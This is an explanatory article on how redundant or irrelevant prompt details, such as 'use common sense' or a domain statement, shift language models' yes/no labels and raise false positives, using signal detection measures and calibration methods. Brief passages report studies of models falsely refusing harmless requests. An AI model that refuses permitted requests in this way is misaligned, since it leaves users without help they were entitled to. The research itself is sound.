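# How irrelevant or redundant prompt details change language model answers and add false positives

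## What counts as an unneeded detail and how false positives are counted

Companies and researchers use large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to other text, to label data in bulk. For example, they use them to screen messages for abuse, sort reviews or find duplicate records in a database. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, any context and the item to be judged. People who write prompts often add sentences that should make no difference, such as an instruction to use common sense or a note about where the data comes from. These additions can change the answers. In yes-or-no tasks, they can also add false positives, which are items the model wrongly labels as having a property.

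Entity matching, a routine job in data cleaning, makes a convenient example. The task is to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same real-world thing. Suppose the two descriptions are "Sony WH-1000XM4 headphones, black" and "Sony WH-1000XM5 headphones, black". The right answer is no, because these are successive models. Here are three prompts for the job:

- Plain: "Do these two descriptions refer to the same thing? Answer yes or no."
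- With a commonsense cue (an instruction to use everyday knowledge or reasoning): the same text, followed by "Use common sense."
- With a domain statement (a sentence saying what kind of data the items come from): the same text, followed by "These are product listings."

Real prompts look much like this. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023) compared "Do the two entity descriptions match?" with "Do the two product descriptions match?" *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a prompt to label a set of facts as true, altered or fictional. The prompt includes the subject area just before the list of facts.

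A careful reader would expect the same answer from all three versions, because neither added sentence bears on whether the XM4 and the XM5 are the same product. Labellers are expected to use common sense without being told, and the descriptions are already recognisable as product listings. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) states this expectation formally as M(p) ≡ M(τ(p)) for every problem p, where M is the model and τ is a change that preserves the meaning of the problem. The changes it considers include placing a problem in a context that should not affect the reasoning.

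The expectation is weak because people seldom add words for no reason. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) sets out philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which include that a speaker should be relevant and give neither too much information nor too little. A reader who assumes that the prompt's writer follows these maxims will look for a reason the writer included "use common sense". The reader may conclude that the literal answer is wrong and that a single digit in a model number should not matter, and so answer yes. That answer is still a false positive if the user meant nothing by the phrase, but the inference behind it is not foolish.

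### Redundant details, irrelevant details and details that only look idle

A redundant detail is an instruction or fact that the task already implies. An irrelevant detail is text that does not affect the right answer. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) takes a taxonomy of relevant, redundant and irrelevant information from Low and colleagues (1973) and applies it to the answers that models write, but it fits prompts equally well.

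Redundant details seem to be common in prompts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 requirements for three tasks, such as writing product descriptions, and measured how often models met each one when the prompt left it out. Among requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the models complied at least 98% of the time without being told in 65.2% of cases. The three models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. Compliance also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was left out as when it was stated, so stating a requirement that models usually meet anyway may still make the output more consistent.

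In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of irrelevant detail. They searched for system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's text) with no visible connection to the task. For mathematics problems, they rejected any candidate containing words such as "equation" or "calculate". The remaining prompts consisted of personas, rituals and rules of tone, and some of these still steered the answers.

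True details that look unnecessary but narrow the task are harder to classify. "These are product listings" is redundant for the headphones. But suppose the two descriptions are of a paperback and a hardback of the same novel. A librarian might call them the same book, while a shop sells them as two products. Here the domain statement determines the right answer, so ignoring it would be a mistake. Whether a detail is redundant therefore depends on the item as well as the sentence, and the same sentence at the top of a prompt can be redundant for 900 items and necessary for the other 100. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) gives a similar reason for trying domain wording, suggesting that it may supply "implicit semantic priors". The wording may also shift the label prior, the probability a model gives to each label before it sees an informative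 item.

Programming tasks also contain details that are true and included for a reason but can still cause errors. A problem statement often gives bounds on the size of the input, though a correct general program works with or without them. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes failures in which such a bound pushed the model towards an optimised solution with a structural bug. Without the bound, the model wrote a simpler, more general program that was harder to get wrong.

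Shorter prompts are not necessarily safer, because deleting the wrong sentence leaves a prompt underspecified. Yang and colleagues define an underspecified prompt as one that omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined which features of 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o went with made-up answers. Excessive detail was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of a riskier rating, and lack of specificity with about 2.4 times the odds. The study did not edit the questions to test for cause, but these associations suggest that vagueness is the larger hazard.

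### Where the added text sits

Added text can go into the instructions or into the item itself. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) tested both with school mathematics problems in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*. One problem concerns Claire, who makes a three-egg omelette every morning. One version adds a detail to the problem that doesn't change the answer: Claire is "a fitness enthusiast" who believes in a protein-rich breakfast. Another ends with an instruction to put the name of a colour before every adjective. A third surrounds the problem with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles that fill up to 90% of the model's context window. GPT-4o gave 62.5% fewer correct answers with the added documents, and no fewer with either of the short additions. Each condition had only 56 problems, so the study could have missed small effects.

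A detail's place in the prompt also matters for data labelling because a sentence in the instructions is the same for every item, so it can push all the answers in one direction. Distracting text inside the items varies from one to the next, so it probably acts more like noise. The commonsense cue and the domain statement are both in the instructions.

Experiments that use math problems, such as the omelette experiment, can show that unneeded details change answers and reduce accuracy, but not that they add false positives. A wrong sum is neither a false positive nor a false negative, because the answer is a number rather than a yes or no.

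### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A yes-or-no judgment has four possible outcomes:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Item has the property | true positive | false negative |
| Item lacks the property | false positive | true negative |

Three rates summarise the table. Recall is the share of truly positive items that the model labels positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that the model labels positive. Precision is the share of items labelled positive that are truly positive. Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, so they do not depend on how many positives and negatives the data contains. Precision uses a column, which mixes the two rows, so when positives are rare, false positives can far outnumber true positives even at a modest false positive rate.

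Positives are usually rare in matching tasks. One of the test sets that Peeters and colleagues used, with listings from two online shops, has 206 matching pairs and 1,000 non-matching ones. Their main results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 falls when a model misses more matches or reports more false ones, so a lower score could mean either. Peeters and colleagues counted an answer as a match if it contained the word "yes" and as a non-match otherwise. Under that rule, an added phrase that makes a model give longer, less direct answers could change the number of positives even if the model's judgment stayed the same.

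A test can measure false positives only if it includes negative items, whose correct answer is "no" or "false". Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) gives the example of a memory test with 25 faces, all of which the participant has seen before. Someone who answers "yes" to every face gets a perfect score, but may have an excellent memory or none at all. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (2024) avoids this problem by turning each example into a true statement and a false one. A "false" response to the true statement is a false negative, and a "true" response to the false statement is a false positive. The models it tested erred mostly towards false negatives.

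The same counting method applies to tasks that do not look like labelling. A model that refuses a harmless request has in effect judged it harmful, so a false refusal is a false positive for harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) score refusals this way in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treating an unsafe request as the positive item and a refusal as the "yes".

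### Discriminability and the decision threshold

An added phrase could raise the false positive rate by making the model worse at telling positives from negatives, or by making it more likely to answer yes whatever the input. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two effects.

The theory assumes that each item produces a score, the strength of the evidence that the item is positive. Positive items score higher on average, but the scores of positives and negatives overlap. The judge answers yes when the score exceeds a decision threshold. Discriminability is how far apart the two groups of scores lie, wherever the judge draws the line. The usual measure is

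d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, d′ is the distance between the average positive and the average negative in units of standard deviation. At zero the judge cannot tell the groups apart. A companion measure gives the position of the threshold:

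c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, negative when the judge leans towards yes, and positive when the judge leans towards no.

Instructions can change people's decision thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the definition of reasonable doubt in the instructions affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Telling a model to "use common sense" might similarly change its threshold without changing what it can detect.

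Accuracy does not separate sensitivity, measured by d′, from willingness to say yes. Wixted compares a participant who recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of new ones with another who recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. Models can also have similar accuracy but differ in how readily they say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports on two small models that had to decide when to call an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of recall and the share of negatives correctly rejected) were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

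### A worked example

Suppose the scores of non-matching and matching pairs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 1.5, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. With the plain prompt, the model answers yes when the score exceeds 1.0. Adding a phrase to the prompt lowers this threshold to 0.6 without changing the scores.

| | Plain prompt | With the added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
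| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recall | 69% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 27% |
| Accuracy, half the items positive | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| False positives, 100 positives in 1,000 items | about 143 | about 247 |
| Precision, 100 positives in 1,000 items | about 33% | about 25% |
| Accuracy, 100 positives in 1,000 items | 82.6% | 73.5% |

On a balanced test set, the phrase looks harmless or even slightly helpful because accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the two averages, and is nearly flat around that peak. The old threshold is a little above 0.75 and the new one is a little below. Among 1,000 balanced items, about 120 answers change from no to yes. About 62 of these changes correct a missed match and 58 create a false positive, so accuracy barely changes despite many prediction flips (answers to the same item that change when only the surrounding text has changed).

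On data where one item in ten is a match, the same phrase adds about 104 false positives and finds 12 more matches. A person checking the flagged pairs would see three false positives for every real match instead of two. A developer who tested the phrase on balanced data would not have seen this problem before using it on a real product catalogue.

Accuracy can also fall without a rise in false positives. Suppose that distracting text inside the items makes the evidence less clear and lowers the average score of positive items from 1.5 to 1.0, with the threshold still at 1.0. Recall drops to 50% and balanced accuracy to 67%, but the false positive rate is still 16%. Or suppose a phrase makes the model more cautious and raises the threshold from 1.0 to 1.4, with the original scores. Balanced accuracy falls to 73%, while the false positive rate halves to 8%. An experiment that reports only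 accuracy therefore cannot show whether false positives rose, regardless of whether accuracy fell or stayed stable.

Moving the threshold is sometimes correct. If the prompt truthfully states that one pair in ten is a match, a model will be right most often if it requires more evidence before answering yes. With the scores above, the best threshold rises from 0.75 to about 2.2. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested models against this standard by stating a base rate for a yes-or-no judgment of whether a person or an AI had written a text. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, adjusted too little for the stated rate, and most of the assistant versions adjusted too much. "Use common sense" gives no information about how common matches are, so a model has no comparable reason to move its threshold in response.

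The formula for d′ assumes that both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, which may not be true of real models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, checked the second assumption in three models over 168,000 trials of a factual task and found unequal spreads in all three. When the spreads are unequal, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in discriminability. If the matching pairs in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.6 would move the calculated d′ from 1.33 to 1.20 with no change in the scores. Small differences in d′ between two prompts therefore deserve little weight. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing the equal-spread assumption requires graded responses, not just yes-or-no answers. Where a developer gives access to a language model's logits, the raw scores for possible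 next tokens, a tester can use the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" as the graded score and see directly whether an added phrase has shifted every item's score or changed the order of the items.

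## Commonsense and reasoning cues

Telling a model to "use common sense" permits it to rely on knowledge that is not in the text. Most language tasks need some of that knowledge, but relying on it is a hazard when the task is to report what a text contains, such as a causal link between two events, because everyday knowledge suggests many links that the writer never stated.

### How a plausible link could become a "yes"

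Take the sentence "The bakery raised its prices, and two customers stopped coming." Suppose a labelling task counts a causal link only where the writer states one. The right answer here is no, because "and" joins the two events without explaining either. With a commonsense cue in the prompt, a false positive could arise in four steps:

1. The cue makes knowledge from outside the sentence admissible as evidence.
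2. The model looks for a connection between the events and finds an ordinary one: higher prices drive customers away.
3. The connection is so ordinary that the model treats it as part of what the sentence means.
4. The question does not separate "the writer states this" from "this is probably true", so the model answers yes.

This account predicts errors on some items and not on others:

| Sentence | Link stated? | Link plausible? | Predicted effect of the cue |
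|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery raised its prices, so two customers stopped coming. | Yes | Yes | None, since the answer is already yes |
| The bakery raised its prices, and two customers stopped coming. | No | Yes | More false positives |
| The bakery raised its prices, and two customers got married. | No | No | None, or fewer false positives |

A cue that only lowered the decision threshold would add false positives on implausible links as well as plausible ones. An experimenter could therefore tell the two effects apart by sorting the negative items by plausibility.

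Whether the inference is a mistake depends on the labelling standard. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, cite a news sentence about a woman who returned to her workplace with a gun minutes after her suspension and injured a co-worker. No word in the sentence links the suspension to the injury, yet the correct label in their task is "causal". A commonsense cue might help a model label this sentence correctly but make it more likely to mislabel the bakery example.

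Everyday knowledge can also favour "no". Someone familiar with headphones knows that the XM4 and the XM5 are different products, so "use common sense" could remove a false positive from the matching task as easily as add one. The mechanism gives reason to expect more answers that agree with what is usually true, but not more positives in general.

A direct test of whether a commonsense cue adds false positives would count them with and without the cue in an otherwise identical prompt. None of the experiments below did this. The closest ones either counted false positives after adding a different kind of cue or mentioned world knowledge in the prompt without isolating its effect.

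### Over-inference without a cue

Models can infer too much even when nothing in the prompt encourages it. Gao and colleagues asked four OpenAI models whether pairs of events in a sentence were causally related, using three collections of human-labelled text. GPT-4 recognised 92% to 97% of the causal pairs but also labelled 59% to 66% of the non-causal pairs as causal. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on each collection, mislabelled 12% to 16% of the non-causal pairs but missed many more of the causal ones. In one collection, where causal pairs were rare, only 6.1% of the pairs that GPT-4 labelled causal were actually causal.

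Gao and colleagues call this tendency "causal hallucination" and observe that it grew as OpenAI updated its models. On the EventStoryLine collection, the false positive rate was 32% for text-davinci-003, 46% for GPT-3.5 and 59% for GPT-4. Recall also rose, from 74% for text-davinci-003 to 95% for GPT-4. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 for text-davinci-003 and 1.4 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was somewhat better at separating causal from non-causal pairs and much more likely to label any pair causal.

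A second task used COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about everyday events, each with two candidate causes or effects. GPT-4 chose the right candidate, the more plausible of the two, 98.1% of the time. When the researchers split each question into two yes-or-no items, it still accepted 97.9% of the right candidates, but it also accepted 61.5% of the wrong ones. A multiple-choice test doesn't reveal this over-inference because the model only has to rank the options, so it can answer correctly even if it would also accept the weaker one.

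The researchers suggest two causes. The first is that writers often state that one event led to another but seldom list unrelated events, so training text has few examples of non-causation. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. To test the second cause, they applied this method to FLAN-T5-Large, a small open model. Its false positive rate rose from between 77% and 87%, depending on the collection, to about 99%. The model already answered yes to nearly everything before this training, so the increase is weak evidence about why GPT-4 did so. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and their error rates should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

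More recent evidence of over-inference comes from biomedical labelling. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini to label passages from research articles with concepts from standard vocabularies. Annotators had labelled some concepts that a passage only implies, so the models had to infer a certain amount. The researchers then examined by hand 104 labels, from 20 passages, that had no match among the human annotations. The passage supported 18 of them, and the annotators had simply missed those. The other 86 were real errors:

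| Type of error | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalisation | 31 | The model took one observation or outcome as proof of a whole process |
| Inferential overreach | 28 | The model added a causal or logical step that the passage lacks |
| Lexical triggering | 11 | A keyword brought up an associated concept, such as "testis" and the development of male gonads |
| Granularity mismatch | 11 | The concept was too broad or too narrow |
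| Semantic scope shift | 5 | The concept was of the wrong kind, such as memory instead of learning |

Inferential overreach accounts for about 33% of the 86 real errors in Liu and colleagues' study. They report 26.9%, but that is its share of all 104 labels. Inferential overreach and over-generalisation together account for more than two-thirds of the real errors. The bakery error would count as inferential overreach, since the model adds a cause that isn't in the text.

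The study did not test the effect of a cue, because every passage went through the same prompts. However, in one prompt the researchers encouraged inference by telling the model to sort candidate concepts into four groups, including concepts "plausibly inferred from domain knowledge but not logically required". Their example was a passage about elevated pulmonary pressure, from which an expert might infer that blood vessels had narrowed. The researchers kept the concepts in this group, but they suggest leaving them out when precision matters most. Comparing results with and without the group would show how many false positives came from encouraging inference, but their error analysis does not break the errors down by group.

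### Cues to reason

Gao and colleagues conclude that both worked examples and step-by-step prompts made causal hallucination worse. Their evidence is much stronger for the examples. These are their results for text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine, with false positive rates and d′ calculated from the accuracies they report:

| Change to the prompt | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
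| None | 74.4% | 32.3% | 1.1 |
| 1 causal and 2 non-causal examples | 92.4% | 64.7% | 1.1 |
| 2 causal and 4 non-causal examples | 98.4% | 81.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 causal and 48 non-causal examples | 71.7% | 23.0% | 1.3 |
| The constraint "one-step" | 44.4% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.8% | 57.6% | −0.6 |

Adding a few examples to the prompt made the model answer yes far more often, even when most of the examples were non-causal. But with four causal and two non-causal examples, the false positive rate of the older text-davinci-002 fell from 56.9% to 49.0%. Adding the constraint "one-step", which narrows the kind of causation in question, cut false positives by about three-quarters but also caused many missed links. In all these cases d′ hardly changed, which suggests a shift in the threshold for answering yes.

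With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, the model was wrong more than half the time on both causal and non-causal pairs. A greater tendency to see causes can't alone explain this, because the model would then have found more of the real ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the result to poor reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the model wrote long responses without a clear yes or no, which would count as wrong for both kinds of pair. In that case, 57.6% overstates the true false positive rate.

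The same cue had a smaller effect on e-CARE, a set of questions that require everyday and specialist knowledge. Recall rose from 41.0% to 47.4%, and the false positive rate rose from 13.6% to 19.3%. This is close to a direct test, since it adds one phrase to a fixed prompt and counts errors on negative items separately. But the added phrase was a cue to reason rather than to use common sense, and the result covers only one model, which is now obsolete.

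Gao and colleagues also tried worked examples that included written-out reasoning. On EventStoryLine, the false positive rate for six examples was 58.9% with reasoning and 61.8% without. On e-CARE, it was 48.9% with reasoning and 33.5% without. So the reasoning had no consistent effect, and much of the damage that Gao and colleagues attribute to step-by-step prompting came from the examples.

In a larger set of comparisons, adding "Let's think step by step" had almost no effect on false refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied models that refuse harmless requests such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three versions of the same safety data: refusals without reasons, reasons without refusals, and both together. They tested each model on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with and without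 the phrase in front of each request.

That gives 24 comparisons. The false refusal rate rose in 12, fell in eight and stayed the same in four. The changes ranged from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 8, with an average rise of 0.3 points. The two largest rises, of 7 and 8 points, were in models trained on refusals without reasons. The tests were sensitive enough to detect a large effect, since models trained on reasons alone had false refusal rates 13 to 34 points lower than the others. These results show that a stock reasoning phrase need not add false positives. They are weaker evidence about commonsense cues, because the phrase is meant to prompt more reasoning steps rather than more use of outside knowledge.

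Even a cue with no content can change a model's answers if it appears inside the test item. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to judge pairs of answers and inserted a short phrase between the two answers. The phrases were "wait wait", "Let me think" and a remark about having second thoughts. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the worst cases on data about which response people prefer, and usually by 2% to 9% on factual questions. Models that write out their reasoning before answering changed their answers more often than standard models did.

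The wrong answer always came second in these tests, so they show a drift towards the second option but give no false positive rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that in training text, the words after "wait, let me think" are often a correction, so a model may favour whatever follows them. If so, the cue would raise accuracy when the right answer came second. Randomising the order, as the researchers did in a separate test with longer fake arguments, would show whether such cues also make models worse at judging.

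Wang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding instructions. Some of these prompts raised accuracy on factual questions by up to 10%. But on the preference data, asking reasoning models to reflect critically on their judgments sometimes lowered their accuracy by 8%.

### Instructions that mention knowledge of the world

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people and models the same instructions, including one that mentions world knowledge. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. The researchers compared 22 prompt templates, five of which described the task properly, and analysed answers from 504 online workers and four models (T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4).

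One of the five proper templates begins "Using only the above description and what you know about the world" and has the model judge whether the second sentence is "definitely correct". This wording allows the model to use world knowledge but also requires certainty, and "only" discourages it from inferring too much. The other four templates differ from it in several ways. One uses the phrase "we are justified", and another uses "guaranteed true", so a difference in accuracy between templates could not be attributed to the mention of world knowledge.

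The test items also include too few neutral sentence pairs to measure over-inference from a commonsense cue. In a neutral pair, the second sentence might be true but does not follow from the first. A commonsense cue should cause wrong yes answers on these pairs. Each proper template came with 12 pairs, and the right answer was no for six of them. Four of those six were contradictions, and only two were neutral.

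In a pilot study, an undergraduate given this template judged 32 sentence pairs and got all of them right, including the half where the correct answer was no. The student evidently did not read "what you know about the world" as permission to accept anything plausible. This is only one person, but the result suggests that the phrase can be harmless when the rest of the instruction is strict.

Another of the 22 templates, which asks whether two passages have the same meaning, comes closer to showing over-inference. Webson and colleagues chose five pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first but covered only a minor point, so the right answer was no. People answered no every time. T0++ and GPT-4 answered yes to all five, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 answered yes to three. The models seem to have answered a looser question, whether the second sentence was true given the first. Those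 yes answers would be false positives for a user looking for duplicate records.

People and models behaved much more alike when the added sentence was irrelevant to the task. One template gave no instruction and placed a complaint about Middle English grammar between the two sentences. People judged inference correctly 79% of the time, and the models scored between 67% and 83%. Both treated inference as the default task and mostly ignored the complaint.

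However, people do not always ignore odd instructions. In the pilot, one participant was asked to say whether each sentence was grammatical and found that nearly all were. The participant then decided that "grammar" might include whether the statement was valid, and answered on that basis. Grice's maxims predict this kind of search for a purpose, which in this case changed the task the participant performed.

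Models can also fail to use everyday knowledge that a task depends on. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several well-known models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. The researchers built SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation.

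Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and declining to proceed on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 did so on 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Scores were lower on requests with more distracting numbers. These rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote and selected requests that a strong model had got wrong.

Most of these failures are not due to a lack of knowledge. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but complied with the request anyway on 44.0% of the items. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying facts in such cases without the misleading task, the models could often supply them. Short additions to the prompt also closed much of the gap without retraining.

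A cue to apply everyday knowledge therefore seems to help on SaliTrap, perhaps through the same process that causes errors on the bakery example. In both cases, the model adds something the text leaves out. The fact that a car must be at the car wash to be washed is certain and decides the answer, whereas the link between the bakery's prices and its customers is only likely and doesn't count under the task's rules.

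SaliTrap cannot show whether such a cue adds false positives, because every request in it is impossible. It would also need matched requests that are possible, such as walking 50 metres to a café. If the same additions to the prompt led models to object to those requests, the objections would be false positives.

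## Naming the domain of the data

A domain statement could make one label more likely before the model weighs the item, whereas a commonsense cue may change how the model interprets it. Suppose we tell a model "These are posts from an extremist forum" and ask whether each post is hateful. If most text about such forums in the training data concerns hatred, the model may lean towards yes from the start and flag a harmless post about the forum's rules on slight evidence. The statement would have raised the label prior for "hateful", which has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold.

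The shift would be justified if most posts on the forum were hateful. "These are product listings" doesn't indicate how common matches are, so any shift it causes comes from the model's own associations.

### Measuring the prior with meaningless text

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that a domain can bias the label in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*. They studied prompts that contain a few labelled examples followed by the item to label. In their example, a model reads medical descriptions and decides whether each patient is sick or healthy. Medical writing is mostly about people with health problems, so its ordinary vocabulary is more strongly linked to "sick" than to "healthy", and the model leans towards "sick" whatever the description says.

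They call this domain-label bias and distinguish it from two other biases. Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label's name regardless of context, perhaps because the word is common in training text. Context-label bias comes from the prompt, as when a model favours the label of the last example.

To measure domain-label bias, the researchers gave the model text with no meaning and recorded the probability of each label. One kind of text consisted of random English words. The other consisted of random words from the dataset, and both were as long as the dataset's average item. The bias is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

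bias = ½ Σ |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random in-domain words)|

The sum runs over the labels y. With two labels, the result is how much the in-domain words change the probability of either label.

The clearest case was TweetEval-hate, a collection of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". When given random English words, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave the two labels equal probability. When given random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a prior probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, a bias of about 0.45. Random words from film reviews caused no such shift between "positive" and "negative".

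GPT-J also labelled most of the real tweets as hate. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 32.8. The dataset was nearly balanced, and a model that always answered "hate" would score 33.3 on a balanced set. Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest in detection tasks, such as finding hate speech or irony, where favouring the label being detected produces false positives. On three tweet datasets with a large bias, neither more examples nor larger versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, reliably helped.

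### Why domain words are not a domain statement

Fei and colleagues gave the model words from the domain rather than a sentence naming it. There are several reasons to doubt that the two would have the same effect.

Unlike the phrase "These are tweets", random words from a hate-speech dataset include words from hateful tweets, so a jumble of them looks somewhat like a hateful tweet. Part of the 0.95 may therefore reflect real evidence.

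The researchers' standard template for this dataset also puts "Tweet:" in front of every input. If they used it when measuring the priors, the prompt named the type of text in both conditions, and the model still showed no preference when the words were random English. In that case, naming the type of text was not enough to shift the prior, although naming a topic, such as extremism, might do more.

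Domain-label bias also depends on a link between the domain's vocabulary and the names of the labels. When the researchers replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", it made little difference whether they corrected the model's answers using in-domain words or English ones, which indicates that the bias had gone. "Hate" is much more closely linked than "yes" to the vocabulary of hateful tweets, so a domain statement is probably riskier when the model must answer with a word from the domain than when it answers yes or no.

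One test did add text about the domain. The instruction for TweetEval-hate told the model to label tweets that are hateful against immigrants or women as "hate" and other tweets as "neutral". With instructions like this, average macro-F1 across three tweet datasets barely changed for GPT-3 (47.4 to 47.7) and rose for text-davinci-002 (58.5 to 64.1). These instructions both define the labels and name the domain, so one part could have raised the scores while the other lowered them. Macro-F1 also combines false positives with missed cases.

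Word-level associations still affect newer models. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) finds that Anthropic's Haiku model over-flags online posts that address someone directly. When the researchers asked about toxicity and checked the answers against hate-speech labels, Haiku's false-positive rate on Reddit rose by 0.70 percentage points with each level of reply, and the number of second-person words accounted for the whole rise. On the social network Gab, the rate rose by 2.12 points per level, and these words accounted for about half of the rise. Some of these false positives occur because a rude reply can be toxic without being hateful. As with GPT-J, the misleading words are in the items being labeled.

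### Dividing by the prior

If a prior causes false positives, a tester can measure it and divide it out. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first version of this method, contextual calibration. The tester replaces only the item in the prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, but in one sentiment prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

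Let p be the list of label probabilities for a real item and p_cf the list for the content-free input. The corrected scores are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Multiplying by the matrix diag(p_cf)⁻¹ divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order, so the model's answer is the label with the largest ratio.

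Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the dataset. In their version, domain-context calibration, the prior is an average over M random texts:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) Σ P(y | random in-domain text, C)

and the answer is the label y with the largest value of

P(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C)

where x is the item and C is the rest of the prompt. They used 20 random texts and found that 50 unlabelled items supplied enough words.

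Suppose the prior is 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", as it was for GPT-J, and the model labels three invented posts:

| Post | P(hate) | P(neutral) | Hate ratio | Neutral ratio | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless complaint | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.00 | hate | neutral |
| Open abuse | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.40 | hate | hate |
| Veiled abuse | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 1.40 | hate | neutral |

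For the harmless complaint, dividing by the prior gives 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, for hate and 0.10 / 0.05, or 2, for the other label, which corrects the false positive. But the correction also makes the model miss the veiled abuse. With two labels, dividing by the prior is the same as requiring P(hate) to exceed 0.95 instead of 0.5. Calibration therefore moves the decision threshold but doesn't change the order of the items, so the model's discriminability stays the same.

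Moving the threshold can still help a great deal when the original one is badly placed. With one sentiment prompt from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 gave "Positive" such high probabilities that the usual threshold of 0.5 produced frequent false positives. A threshold of 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time. On TweetEval-hate, contextual calibration raised GPT-J's macro-F1 only from 32.8 to 36.4, while domain-context calibration raised it to 61.2. Contextual calibration missed most of the bias because it estimates bias from the input "N/A", which contains none of the tweets' vocabulary.

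A domain statement is different because it is part of C. It is present in the "N/A" prompt, so contextual calibration would include its effect. To measure how far the statement moves the prior, a tester could run the "N/A" prompt with and without it.

### What calibration needs and where it fails

Both methods need the probability of each label, which some companies do not supply with their models. A user who sees only the answers can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is slow and imprecise.

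The probabilities may also be too extreme to correct. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another. Confidence calculated from the logits was often close to 1.0 whether the answer was right or wrong. If a model gives a false "yes" a probability of 0.999, dividing by a prior of 0.95 will not change the answer to "no".

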